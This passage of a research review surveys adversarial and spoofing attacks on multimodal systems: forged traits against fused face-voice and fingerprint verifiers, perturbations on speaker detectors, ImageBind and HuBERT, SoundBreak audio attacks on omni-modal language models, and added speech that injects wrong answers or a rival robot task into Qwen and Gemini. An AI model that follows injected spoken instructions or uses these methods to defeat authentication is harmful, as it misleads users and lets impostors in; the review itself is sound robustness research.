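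A higher threshold for the sum can also stop an attacker who forges only one input. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so an impostor whose face scores 0.2 can reach at most 1.2. With a threshold of 1.3, no forged voice can get this impostor accepted. But Anna now needs 1.3 too, and an attacker can lock her out by pushing her voice score below 0.5, just as under the both-must-pass rule.

### Forging one trait

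Researchers in biometrics, the study of recognising people by bodily traits, long assumed that combining traits made a system safer, since an impostor would have to fake all of them. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju challenged that assumption for a system that combined face and fingerprint. They simulated a perfect copy of a user's fingerprint by giving the impostor a genuine user's fingerprint score. False acceptances rose sharply under two common rules for combining the scores, a weighted sum and the likelihood ratio. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (2010), Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju pointed out that each added trait also gives an intruder another place to attack.

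The likelihood-ratio rule calculates how many times as common each score is among genuine users as among impostors, then multiplies the ratios. Suppose a fingerprint score is 100 times as common among genuine users, while a face score is 10 times as common among impostors. The product is 100 × 1/10 = 10, which favours accepting the person even though the face doesn't match. If designers know the score distributions exactly, no other rule rejects fewer genuine users at a given rate of false acceptance. This guarantee covers only impostors who present their own face and finger.

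Even a poor fake can defeat this rule. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, simulated fakes of varying quality using real scores from 517 people. They set the average score of a fake to

$$\mu_F=\alpha\mu_G+(1-\alpha)\mu_I,$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_I$ are the averages for genuine users and impostors, and shifted the spread of the scores in the same way. An $\alpha$ of 1 is a perfect copy. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, an $\alpha$ of 0.15 gives 0.29, still very close to an ordinary impostor. Yet fingerprints only slightly better than that raised false acceptances in one system from 1% to over 50%.

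Fake faces did less damage than fake fingerprints at first, but good enough ones always raised the false acceptance rate above 10%. The fused score depended more on the fingerprint matcher because it told people apart better than the face matcher did. Giving the most weight to the most accurate trait also makes that trait the most useful for an attacker to forge.

Relying on a single trait is not necessarily safer. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated fakes of different quality and found that fused systems usually, but not always, resisted them better than single-trait systems. However, a forged voice would not affect a system that checked only the face.

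### When requiring both backfires

Actual fakes usually match the user less closely than a perfect copy would. Akhtar (2012) tested fake faces and fingerprints for his thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, and concluded that assuming a fake is a perfect copy does not represent them well. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) measured the difference on a scale where 0 is a typical impostor's score and 1 is a typical genuine user's. Latex fingerprints averaged about 0.40 and alginate ones about 0.08. A photo of the user on a laptop screen reached about 0.91 against the face matchers of the time.

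They then compared fusion rules on new sets of fake fingerprints and faces. Each attack combined one fake trait with one of the impostor's own. They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The table gives the share of impostors accepted.

| Rule | Nothing forged (%) | Fake fingerprint (%) | Fake face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 |
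| Both must pass | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 |

The both-must-pass rule did better than the sum against fake faces, as the bank example would suggest, but much worse against fake fingerprints. It rejects a genuine user whenever either test fails, so keeping those rejections to 2% requires loose thresholds. Impostors with a fake fingerprint still have to pass the face test with their own faces. At least 53.5% of them must have passed it, so the face test stopped fewer than half.

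Results varied widely across 25 runs, with a standard deviation for fake fingerprints of about 14 points under the sum rule and 26 under the both-must-pass rule. Biggio and colleagues used a single threshold for both traits, as this version of the both-must-pass rule requires. A separate, stricter fingerprint threshold might have kept out more fake fingers, but the face test would have had to stay lenient to admit 98% of genuine users.

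So the both-must-pass rule is only as good as the test the attacker doesn't target. A more accurate face matcher would remove most of the problem. *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes* (Korshunov, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a face recogniser on real phone videos of people looking into the camera. It wrongly rejected 0.05% of genuine samples and accepted 0.0% of impostors. Requiring a face match that accurate would turn away almost no genuine users, and a forged voice alone would almost never get an impostor in.

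### How easily can someone forge a voice or a face?

Korshunov and colleagues made fake videos of real people by swapping faces and converting voices, then tested the faces and voices on separate recognisers. In the reported results, the face recogniser accepted more than 95% of the fake frames. The voice recogniser accepted none of the fakes from one conversion method and 15.4% from another, FreeVC, used as supplied. After FreeVC was trained further on recordings like those under attack, the recogniser accepted 94.2% of its fakes.

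They did not fuse the two recognisers, but their figures suggest that someone able to forge both traits would pass both tests about nine times in ten. Requiring a pass on both tests protects against someone who can forge only one trait, but forging the second may now be easy. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* that voice-cloning models trained on very small samples can easily get past commercial speaker verification. Synthetic-speech detectors don't reliably stop these attacks, because they struggle with synthesis methods unlike those in their training data.

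Face and voice checks may not be separate obstacles, because one good photo might give an attacker the raw material to forge both. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) describes FOICE, a method that generates a person's voice from a single photo, using correlations between how people look and how they sound. The generated voices passed the checks of WeChat Voiceprint and Microsoft Azure.

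Combining face and voice recognition seems to help against crude fakes. *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021) reports a test of a combined system in which attackers faked both traits. Replayed recordings were a serious problem for face recognition alone but less so for the combined system, which remained vulnerable to synthesised faces and voices. Because both traits were faked, the test can't show how much the combination would help when an attacker fakes only one and the other doesn't match the target.

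### Weighing each stream by its quality

A fixed sum gives a bad recording the same weight as a good one. Shon and colleagues trained a network to set the weights for each clip. It calculates an attention score for the face, $a_f$, and another for the voice, $a_v$, from both embeddings together, and combines the embeddings as

$$z=\alpha_f\tilde e_f+\alpha_v\tilde e_v,\qquad \alpha_f=\frac{\exp(a_f)}{\exp(a_f)+\exp(a_v)},\qquad \alpha_v=1-\alpha_f .$$

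The tildes mark embeddings that another layer has converted to a common length of 600 numbers. The system computes the weights with the same formula that Tian and Xu's sound-locating classifier used to weight regions of a picture. It then compares the combined embedding $z$ with the claimed person's embedding.

They tested it on clips of 120 speakers from VoxCeleb2, using one video frame and about a second of sound. In two further tests, they replaced the face or voice embedding with random numbers, to imitate a failure such as a face detector picking out something that isn't a face. The table gives equal error rates.

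| System | Both streams clean (%) | Voice replaced by noise (%) | Face replaced by noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, then fused | 5.78 | 8.19 | 28.18 |
| Attention-weighted fusion | 5.29 | 7.89 | 12.64 |
| Clean stream alone | – | 8.03 | 14.50 |

When the face input was useless, attention-weighted fusion made less than half as many errors as fusing separate scores. In both noise tests, it did slightly better than the clean stream alone, which Tian and Xu's classifier never did under the attacks tabulated earlier.

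Some of that advantage may come from extra training, because the fusion network was trained on VoxCeleb2 clips, while the single-stream scores came directly from embeddings trained on other datasets. When Shon and colleagues replaced the face embedding with zeros, a simpler fusion network without attention also beat the voice alone, at 13.27%.

More importantly, this was not an adversarial test. Random numbers don't resemble any real voice, so a network can learn to give them little weight. A forged voice produces an embedding that resembles a real voice's, so there is no obvious reason for the network to give it less weight. Because the weights depend on the inputs, an attacker could also try to raise the weight given to the voice.

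An attacker with a good forged voice might be able to shift weight toward the voice by wearing a hat, which requires no computation. The voice received more than its average weight in 72.6% of clips in which the person wore a hat, but in only 29.7% of clips of people with straight hair. This is a correlation, and Shon and colleagues did not test whether putting on a hat changes the weights.

### Adversarial tests of fused verifiers

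Several searches found no published adversarial tests of fused face-voice verification, although they could have missed a small or very recent study. The closest study found is by Lee, Yoon and Choi, who ran FGSM against a system that combines fingerprint, palmprint and iris. They attacked single traits and several together, found the system vulnerable, and noted that little work exists on attacking individual traits within such systems.

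The experiments with fakes are still a good guide to what to expect. A rule that combines finished scores receives only two numbers, so its decision doesn't depend on whether a high voice score came from a clone, a replayed recording or a perturbation. If a perturbation of the impostor's own voice raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, the outcome is the same as in the bank example.

Simulating a perfect copy may even be more realistic for perturbations than it was for rubber fingers, because a white-box attacker can keep adjusting the recording until it scores as high as a genuine user's, or higher, if the perturbation is allowed to be large enough. It may not need to be large. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes perturbations too small to see that still undermine face verification.

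The effect of an attack is much harder to predict for systems that combine embeddings before scoring them, because a change in one stream can alter how the system uses the other. Testing such a system would mean attacking each stream separately and reporting impersonations and lockouts separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the trade-off between the two.

### Who is speaking?

Active speaker detection differs from the other tasks because neither the audio nor the video is enough on its own. A moving mouth may be chewing, and a clear voice may belong to someone off screen. A detector should output "speaking" only when there is speech and the visible person is producing it. Removing the attacked stream is therefore a less natural fallback than it is for the cello classifier, where either stream is often enough to identify the instrument.

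In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked TalkNet, which uses a sequence of cropped faces and the matching sound to estimate the probability that a person is speaking in each frame. TalkNet encodes the faces and sound separately, uses cross-attention layers to update each stream's features with information from the other, and then joins the results.

TalkNet's mAP was 92.58% on the full evaluation set of 8,015 clips. The attacks targeted 450 clips that it had classified correctly, half of them showing someone speaking, so its score before any attack was 100%. The attacks used PGD with full access to the model.

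| Stream attacked | mAP (%) | Largest change to the sound | Largest change to the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 99 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Video | 77 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 65.2 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

A random ranking would score about 50% with equal numbers of speaking and silent clips, so the joint attack removed more than two thirds of the detector's advantage over guessing. Attacking the video alone removed nearly half.

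Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on sound barely affect the detector, and suggest that this may be because a clip has far fewer sound samples than pixels. But their sound budget was also numerically 1,000 times smaller than their image budget. The two budgets have no common scale, so the ratio doesn't show how much weaker the sound attack was, but the difference means that the 99% can't show that sound is safe.

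Compared with attacks on speech recognition, the change allowed to the sound seems very small. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1 and peaks at 1, a change of 0.0005 is 66 dB below the peak. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a speech recogniser needed a change 31 dB below the peak on average, which is more than 50 times larger in amplitude. That attack had a much harder goal, making the recogniser output a complete sentence of the attacker's choice, but TalkNet's sound stream was clearly not tested against a change that large here.

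By itself, this tiny change to the sound lowered mAP by one point, but adding it to the video attack lowered it by almost 12 points more than the video attack alone. The clean video had probably been compensating for the altered sound.

Chen and colleagues chose perturbation budgets meant to make the changes hard to notice, and checked this with five volunteers and 12 pairs of clips. The volunteers were asked which of two clips matched a reference and were right 53.3% of the time, close to guessing. But the altered clips had changes to both sound and image, so the test doesn't show how much louder the sound perturbation could have been before anyone heard it.

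The damage also depends on which clips researchers select. When Chen and colleagues later compared TalkNet with versions trained to resist attacks, they used only clips that every version classified correctly. On these clips, the same joint attack reduced the original TalkNet to 47.8%, compared with 65.2% on the first selection. They report no results for detectors that use a single stream, so neither of the two baselines is available for this task.

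Perturbations computed using two modified versions of TalkNet had almost no effect on the original model. One version lacked the cross-attention layers, and the other took different audio features as input. An attacker without the original model's parameters would therefore have needed a better method.

Errors in active speaker detection can also weaken identity checks. Chen and colleagues note that a verifier may first use an active speaker detector to confirm that the voice belongs to the visible person. If an impostor plays a clone of Anna's voice while holding up her photo, the voice and face may both match, and her motionless lips may be the only sign of the attack. An attack on the video that makes the detector classify her as speaking would remove that safeguard.

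## Are pretrained audio-visual encoders and omni-modal models more robust?

Published tests give little reason to think that pretrained audio-visual encoders and omni-modal models are more robust. When Hussain and colleagues attacked only the sound given to VideoLLaMA2, a language model that also takes sound and video, its accuracy on questions about everyday clips fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. Two Qwen models lost only about 5% of their correct answers, but they were tested with a version of the attack that had also done little to VideoLLaMA2. Pretraining also adds a risk, because many systems share the same few encoders and a perturbation made for one encoder can damage every system built on it.

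### How the encoders learn

A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled recordings. For HuBERT, software first sorts short stretches of speech into clusters of similar sounds. The network then receives speech with some stretches hidden and learns to predict their clusters. AV-HuBERT does the same with voices and lip movements together. When Shi and colleagues trained it on noisy speech, they took the correct clusters from the clean recording, so the network had to learn to ignore the noise.

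According to *AV2Wav* (2023), which builds a speech-cleaning system on AV-HuBERT, this training should produce features that stay the same whichever stream is missing and whatever noise is present. Such features would help against an attack, but coping with random noise is weak evidence of robustness, and nothing in the training limits how far a computed perturbation moves the features. The search described earlier found no adversarial test of AV-HuBERT, so the evidence has to come from related encoders.

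An omni-modal model feeds the output of encoders like these into a language model. Each encoder turns its stream into tokens, lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for pieces of words. VideoLLaMA2 combines the sound tokens, the video tokens and the question into one sequence, which a 28-layer language model processes.

In each layer, attention sets how much each token draws on the others. Suppose the token that will become the answer gives a weight of 0.6 to the video, 0.2 to the sound and 0.2 to the question. A perturbation that raises the attention scores of the sound tokens by 2 multiplies their weight by about 7.4. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.65 for sound, 0.26 for video and 0.09 for the question. The weight on the video has fallen by more than half, even though the video tokens entering that layer are unchanged.

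### One encoder behind many systems

Some encoders place several kinds of input in a shared space. ImageBind, for example, gives a photo of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" similar embeddings. Developers can then attach a classifier, a search engine or an image generator without training it separately on each kind of input.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked the shared space directly. They picked a random target, such as the text label of an unrelated object, and used PGD to find a small change $\delta$ to an image or sound $x$ that minimises

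$$1-\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,\theta(y_{\text{target}})\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the encoder. The attacker needs no knowledge of what the embedding will be used for.

On ImageBind, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range made a classifier choose the attacker's label for 93% of images. For sound, the attack succeeded on 67% of recordings with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and on all of them with a budget of 0.05. The same classifier chose the right label for only 23% of unaltered recordings.

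The attacked embeddings also lie much closer to their targets than genuine matches do. The average cosine similarity was 0.29 between an image and its own label, and 0.11 between a recording and its own label. Attacked recordings reached 0.78 with the attacker's label.

These tests covered one input at a time, but the similarities suggest that if a system added the scores for image and sound, a clean image could outweigh an ordinary mismatched sound but not an attacked one. For example, a photo of a cello might match "cello" at 0.29 and "guitar" at 0.09. An ordinary guitar recording would add 0.11 to "guitar" and about 0.01 to "cello", so "cello" would still win by 0.30 to 0.20. An attacked recording would add 0.78 to "guitar", which would then win by 0.87 to 0.30.

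The attacks also affected systems that they had not used. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues fed attacked image embeddings to an image generator, 64% of the pictures it produced showed the attacker's target. With clean embeddings, only 42% showed what the original image did. They also aligned thermal images of street scenes with the text "A criminal with a gun" and passed the embeddings to PandaGPT, a language model built on ImageBind. About two thirds of its descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

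### Speech encoders without a known task

The same approach works on encoders for speech alone. In *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, the attacker had HuBERT's parameters but did not know which system would use its features. The attack pushed the features, averaged over HuBERT's layers, as far as possible from their clean values. Besides the intent classifier mentioned earlier, the researchers tested eight speech tasks, including these five. The systems made no mistakes on the clean recordings.

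| Task | Random noise of equal energy (%) | Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed wrongly | 0.05 | 26.76 |
| Keywords recognised | 99.67 | 64.33 |
| Speakers identified | 98.67 | 76.33 |
| Emotions recognised | 99.00 | 78.33 |
| Identity claims judged correctly | 99.67 | 88.33 |

One perturbation method reduced performance on all of these tasks, while random noise had almost no effect on any. In a listening test for *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, five people correctly distinguished attacked recordings from genuine ones 58.89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

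None of this shows that pretraining makes an encoder weaker than one trained from scratch. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) compared the two for speech recognisers with the same architecture. Under direct attack, the recognisers without pretraining output more than 99% of the characters in the attacker's sentence. Most of the pretrained ones were just as easy to control, but one output only 67%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the recognisers without pretraining also made several times as many errors on clean speech as the best pretrained ones.

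Pretraining made a much bigger difference to how well an attack worked across models. Olivier and colleagues used two pretrained speech recognisers to compute perturbations with a thousandth of the energy of the speech, then tried them on 12 other recognisers. The eight with self-supervised pretraining got essentially every word of the original wrong and reproduced between 20% and 81% of the attacker's words, while the other four reproduced less than 8%. The researchers argue that self-supervised training leads different models to learn overlapping features, so a perturbation that exploits those features in one model tends to work on others.

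### SoundBreak's six objectives

*SoundBreak* is the most detailed study of sound-only attacks on omni-modal models. The January 2026 preprint covers VideoLLaMA2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The version Hussain and colleagues published in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adds a fourth model and simulated room echoes.

The perturbation lasts ten seconds and repeats if the clip is longer. Each run started with a recording of ringing bells and adjusted it to serve one of six objectives or all six at once. The researchers trained the perturbations on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, and tested them on AVQA, Music-AVQA (short answers about musical performances) and AVSD (free-form descriptions of people at home). The preprint reports these success rates against VideoLLaMA2, measured as the share of originally correct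 answers that became wrong.

| Objective | What the perturbation is meant to do | AVQA (%) | Music-AVQA (%) | AVSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output likelihood | Make the right answer less probable | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 |
| Encoder | Turn the sound features away from their clean direction | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 |
| Video attention | Reduce attention to the video tokens | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 |
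| Sound attention | Increase attention to the sound tokens | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 |
| Random attention | Push attention towards a random pattern | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 |
| Hidden states | Turn the language model's internal features away from their clean direction | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 |
| All six | Add the objectives with equal weight | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 |

The encoder objective does nearly as much damage on AVQA as all six objectives together, although it uses neither the question nor the right answer. It only has to change the sound encoder's output. The attacks on ImageBind and HuBERT exploited the same weakness, but here a clean video was also available and did not prevent the damage.

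The combined attack also raised the average attention score of the sound tokens from 9.01 to 29.23, while the score of the video tokens fell slightly, from 15.50 to 13.30. The attack designed only to increase attention to sound raised the sound score less, to 21.49, so its search must have stopped before reaching the highest possible score.

Attacks sometimes succeeded more often when they targeted fewer layers. An attack on video attention flipped 27.92% of correct answers when it targeted only the middle layers (11 to 18), compared with 18.72% when it targeted all 28. For hidden states, targeting only the first ten layers raised the success rate from 15.13% to 32.85%. The lower success rates in the table are therefore poor measures of how well VideoLLaMA2 resists each kind of attack.

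### Music and free descriptions

On Music-AVQA, the combined attack flipped only 13.80% of correct answers and the encoder attack 12.92%. But when Hussain and colleagues trained the encoder attack on Music-AVQA instead, it flipped 89.07% of correct answers there and only 2.30% on AVQA. A shared perturbation apparently has to suit the kind of sound it will be mixed with. The low rates therefore don't mean that VideoLLaMA2 is safer with music, since an attacker who knows that a system handles concert videos can train the perturbation on them.

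The AVSD results are harder to interpret. A separate language model judged each description correct or incorrect, and an attack counted as successful if the verdict changed from correct to incorrect. Even the hidden-state attack, which had fairly little effect on AVQA, appears to have succeeded on 41.53% of the descriptions. But descriptions can change in many small ways when the input changes, so any added sound might have changed some of those verdicts. Without a harmless sound for comparison, only the difference between attack objectives is informative, and that is at most 18 points.

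### Would any loud noise have done the same?

The preprint does not include tests with silence, random noise of equal energy, or the original bells. The bells are the most important omission, because a loud bell mixed into every clip could mislead a model about what is making the sound even without optimisation.

The preprint's other results partly fill this gap. Its distortion measurements, explained below, imply that the output-likelihood perturbation had about 14 times the energy of the original sound, yet it flipped only 10.27% of the correct answers on AVQA. The encoder attack started from the same bells and flipped 89.12% with about 1.5 times the energy of the sound. The video-attention attack, which also started from those bells, flipped 18.72% with about 1.3 times the energy. If the measurements and success rates describe the same perturbations, loudness alone can't explain the strongest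 results.

These figures also give a rough idea of the clean baseline, which the preprint doesn't report. VideoLLaMA2 still scored 85.0% on AVQA under the output-likelihood attack, when the original sound was nearly drowned out. The frames, questions and answer options are therefore probably enough to answer most of the questions in this dataset. A version of the model without sound might score about 85%, while the full model scored 3.9% under the combined attack. By this estimate, including the attacked sound lowered the score by about 80 percentage points.

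### Wrong answers or broken ones?

An accuracy of 3.9% is suspiciously low for multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among four options would get about 25%. The combined attack can push accuracy below that because one of its objectives makes the right answer less probable. But the encoder attack doesn't use the right answer, and it still reduced accuracy to 11.0%.

One explanation is that the altered sound strongly suggests something specific, such as a bell, and the model chooses a wrong option that fits. Another is that the model doesn't choose an option at all and gives a reply that the scoring software can't match to any of them. The preprint doesn't distinguish between these two failures, though a user would notice the second much more easily.

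The model's confidence averaged 0.85 on successful combined attacks on AVQA, compared with 0.93 on the clean versions. Since the model was nearly as confident in its wrong answers, low confidence would be a poor way to detect these attacks. But the scores don't show whether the model chose a wrong option or replied in the wrong format, because a fluent reply in the wrong format could be just as confident. Counting how many replies name one of the offered options would be an easy way to find out.

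Some of the preprint's numbers also conflict. It reports that the video-attention attack flipped 18.72% of correct answers but left accuracy at 92.0%. Flipping that share would cut accuracy from 95.6% to 77.7%, or to 82.1% if every originally wrong answer became right. The random-attention figures have the same problem. The figures for the encoder and combined attacks are consistent, so the main finding still holds, but the weaker results need checking.

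### How quiet were the attacks?

Hussain and colleagues say that the attacks can succeed with low perceptual distortion. They measured distortion in two ways. One is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR), which splits the attacked recording $\hat x$ into a part $s$ that is a louder or quieter copy of the clean recording $x$, and a remainder:

$$\text{SI-SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|\hat x-s\|^2},\qquad s=\frac{\hat x\cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\,x .$$

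If a clean recording has the four samples (1, −1, 1, −1), adding the perturbation (2, 2, −2, −2) gives (3, 1, −1, −3). The copy of the clean recording in this result has an energy of 4 and the remainder has an energy of 16, so their ratio is one quarter, or about −6 dB. Changing the volume of the result wouldn't change the ratio.

The preprint's 96% attack scored −6.23 dB, meaning the perturbation had about 4.2 times the energy of the original sound. In the attack on live speech described earlier, the perturbation had only a hundredth of the speech's energy. Even the quietest of the preprint's seven perturbations, from the hidden-state objective, had nearly 90% as much energy as the original sound.

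The second measure, LPIPS, uses a network trained on images to compare spectrograms as pictures. The combined attack scored 0.14 and the encoder attack 0.08, where lower means more alike. LPIPS was designed for pictures, and the preprint reports no listening test to show how different a clip with a score of 0.08 sounds.

The published abstract describes successful attacks with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR of at least 0 dB. In the preprint, the strongest attack on AVQA that meets both conditions targets sound attention and flipped 56.21% of correct answers, which is still a serious failure. At 0 dB, the perturbation is as strong as the original sound. The preprint's 89% and 96% attacks both fall below 0 dB, so their perturbations are stronger than the sound itself.

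The amplitude limits were also generous, ranging from 0.3 to 1.0 on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1. Even the smallest was five times the 0.06 that Tian and Xu used in several experiments. In a separate test of the encoder attack, the success rate rose from 49.2% at a limit of 0.3 to 73.51% at 1.0. These results show that a loud sound can override a clean video in VideoLLaMA2, but not that a sound too faint to notice can.

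### Are the Qwen models safer?

Under the output-likelihood objective, Qwen 2.5 Omni lost 5.10% of its correct answers, Qwen 3 Omni lost 4.40%, and VideoLLaMA2 lost 10.27%. This comparison by itself suggests only a modest advantage for the Qwen models.

The low figure for VideoLLaMA2 is misleading. The 10.27% came from 300,000 updates on 2,000 clips, but the same objective reached 93.15% with 500,000 updates on 10,000 clips. Even 200,000 updates on 1,000 clips reached 64.07%, so the original run seems to have gone unusually badly. Hussain and colleagues note that success rates are sensitive to the random starting conditions. They report these additional runs only for VideoLLaMA2, and similar runs might raise the Qwen figures too.

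There is some evidence that the Qwen sound encoders are harder to disrupt than VideoLLaMA2's. The encoder attack reduced the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features to 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2 (an angle of 60 degrees), 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 Omni, and only 0.93 in Qwen 3 Omni (about 22 degrees). Both Qwen models use an encoder modelled on Whisper's, while VideoLLaMA2 uses BEATs.

But Hussain and colleagues also ran the attacks on Qwen at mixed numerical precision to save memory, while they used full precision for VideoLLaMA2 to keep the gradients stable through the audio processing. Less accurate gradients would weaken the search for an attack and make the Qwen models look safer than they are. The preprint doesn't report how many answers the encoder attack flipped on Qwen, so it is unclear whether the smaller change in features led to better answers.

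### Plain words in place of computed noise

Loud, clear speech can easily mislead Qwen. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested this by adding a voice to the audio and leaving the video unchanged. For MMA-Bench, which asks what object is visible or audible, the voice said that the clip showed some other object. For WorldSense, it read out a wrong option as "the answer". The table shows accuracy before and after they added the voice.

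| Model | Objects seen (%) | Objects heard (%) | WorldSense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 → 63.8 | 46.6 → 34.5 | 48.7 → 24.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 → 86.9 | 57.4 → 47.4 | 55.7 → 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.3 → 96.5 | 95.0 → 84.3 | 69.3 → 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.1 → 97.0 | 95.0 → 92.7 | 67.1 → 51.7 |

The questions about visible objects come closest to testing the clean baseline, because the frames alone contain the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost about 13 points on them, while the two Gemini models lost less than one. On this task, the stronger models rely on the clean stream when the other one is wrong, which Tian and Xu's classifier could not do.

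That ability doesn't extend to harder questions. On WorldSense, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 32 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 15. The wording may be part of the reason, since a voice that announces "the answer" resembles an instruction, and these models are trained to follow instructions.

This study includes the controls that the *SoundBreak* preprint lacks, and they show that the meaning of the added speech caused the errors. Random noise and unrelated speech changed accuracy on WorldSense by less than one point in both models tested. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the wrong option 23.16% of the time when a voice said only that option's letter, 64.03% when the voice read out the full option, and 81.82% when it spoke a short phrase that another language model had written to be persuasive.

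Qwen2.5-Omni-7B resisted attacks better when one stream was clean. On questions about visible objects, it gave the attacker's answer 24.3% of the time when only the speech was misleading, and 50.3% when only the on-screen text was. When both named the same wrong object, the rate was 83.1%, more than the two single-stream rates added together. When they named different wrong objects, the model followed the text 57.6% of the time and the speech 20.5%.

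An unaltered input can help only if it contains relevant information. Chen and Ghadiyaram gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B two camera images and a spoken instruction, and asked it to choose one of ten tasks for a robot arm. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. After they added a second voice asking for a different task, it chose the attacker's task 50 times. The unaltered images showed the robot's surroundings but not what the user wanted, so the model couldn't use them to tell which voice to follow. When they also added matching text to one image, the model chose the attacker's task 140 times.

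The added voice barely changed PandaGPT's accuracy on WorldSense (from 29.5% to 29.4%). This makes it seem the most robust model in the study, but Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute the result to its poor grasp of speech rather than an ability to ignore bad advice. Zhang, Jha and colleagues steered the same model with altered images. A model that resists one attack because it fails to process the input can therefore still be vulnerable to another that works directly on its encoder.

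### Attacks on the video alone

Researchers have also attacked video language models by altering the frames they receive. These models usually process only a sample of a clip's frames and merge their features. *VidDoS* (2026) argues that this merging dilutes faint noise spread across the picture, because small changes in different frames partly cancel out. The attack therefore uses a patch that replaces one region of the picture and works on many videos. It aims to waste computing time by making the model produce long, repetitive text when a "yes" or "no" would do. A patch is easier to see than faint noise, so the attacker gives up some concealment for an attack that still works when frames are sampled.

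*CAVALRY-V* (2025) instead trains a network to generate perturbations for whole videos. On average, its attack lowered scores by 22.8% more than the next best method. In one example, a model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat. In another, the attack failed because the model could answer a question about non-Newtonian fluids from general knowledge, without the video.

That last case complicates any test of an omni-modal model, because the language model's own knowledge acts as a third source of evidence alongside sound and image. If a model answers correctly while its video is under attack, the clean soundtrack may have helped, or the model may have been able to answer without either stream. Testers can tell the difference by asking the same questions with both streams removed. A non-exhaustive search found no study that ran a computed video-only attack on an omni-modal model and reported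 scores with and without a clean soundtrack, so the protection that sound gives these models against such attacks is still unmeasured.

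## Do these attacks work without access to the model, or through the air?

These attacks sometimes work without access to the model or through the air, but they are usually weaker when the attacker can't use the target model's gradients or when the sound has to cross a room. Perturbations made on one model can still fool closely related models, and attackers who account for echoes and cheap loudspeakers have fooled speech systems in real rooms. Several searches found no physical test on an audio-visual model, so nobody has shown how much a clean picture helps against a physical attack.

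### Transfer between similar classifiers

Zhang, Liang and colleagues built eight event classifiers, one for each combination of two image encoders, two sound encoders and two fusion methods. They used one classifier to compute FGSM perturbations of both sound and image, then tested the altered clips on the other seven. The attack succeeded up to 78.3% of the time on that classifier and 31.7% of the time, on average, on the others.

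Even the 31.7% success rate may overstate the attack's effect. In the main experiments, the success rate is the share of attacked clips that the target misclassifies, including any it would have misclassified anyway. Tian and Xu's classifier misclassified 27.6% of clean clips from the same collection. If the seven targets were about as accurate and the 31.7% includes their ordinary mistakes, the transferred perturbations caused very few additional errors.

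Hiding parts of the clip while computing the gradient improved transfer. The attack averages the gradient over several copies of the clip, each with different moments hidden, so the perturbation can't depend too closely on any one of them. Hiding parts of the sound raised the success rate by up to 3.8%, hiding parts of the video by up to 9.3%, and hiding both by up to 13.8%.

### Two attacks designed to transfer

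The first of their two new attacks, the temporal invariance attack, targets features that stay the same throughout a clip. A cello's shape persists from frame to frame, while a particular glint on the varnish doesn't, and different models are more likely to have learned the shape. Write $\bar a_t$ and $\bar v_t$ for the averages of the sound and image features at moment $t$. The attack tries to keep

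$$R=\operatorname{Var}_t(\bar a_t)+\operatorname{Var}_t(\bar v_t)$$

small while it raises the classification loss. If the sound averages at four moments are 2, 4, 2 and 4, their variance is 1. If they are all 3, it is zero, and the attack prefers that perturbation when the loss is the same. It also blurs, rescales, masks or mixes the inputs during the search, for the same reason as before.

The modality misalignment attack pushes the sound features away from the image features by lowering their cosine similarity, $M$. The two attacks combine into one objective:

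$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\;L-\lambda_1R-\lambda_2M .$$

If $\lambda_2$ is 1 and $R$ is zero, a perturbation with a loss of 4 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 3.4, while one with a loss of 3.8 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 3.7. The search picks the second, which does less damage to the source model but is meant to do more damage to other models.

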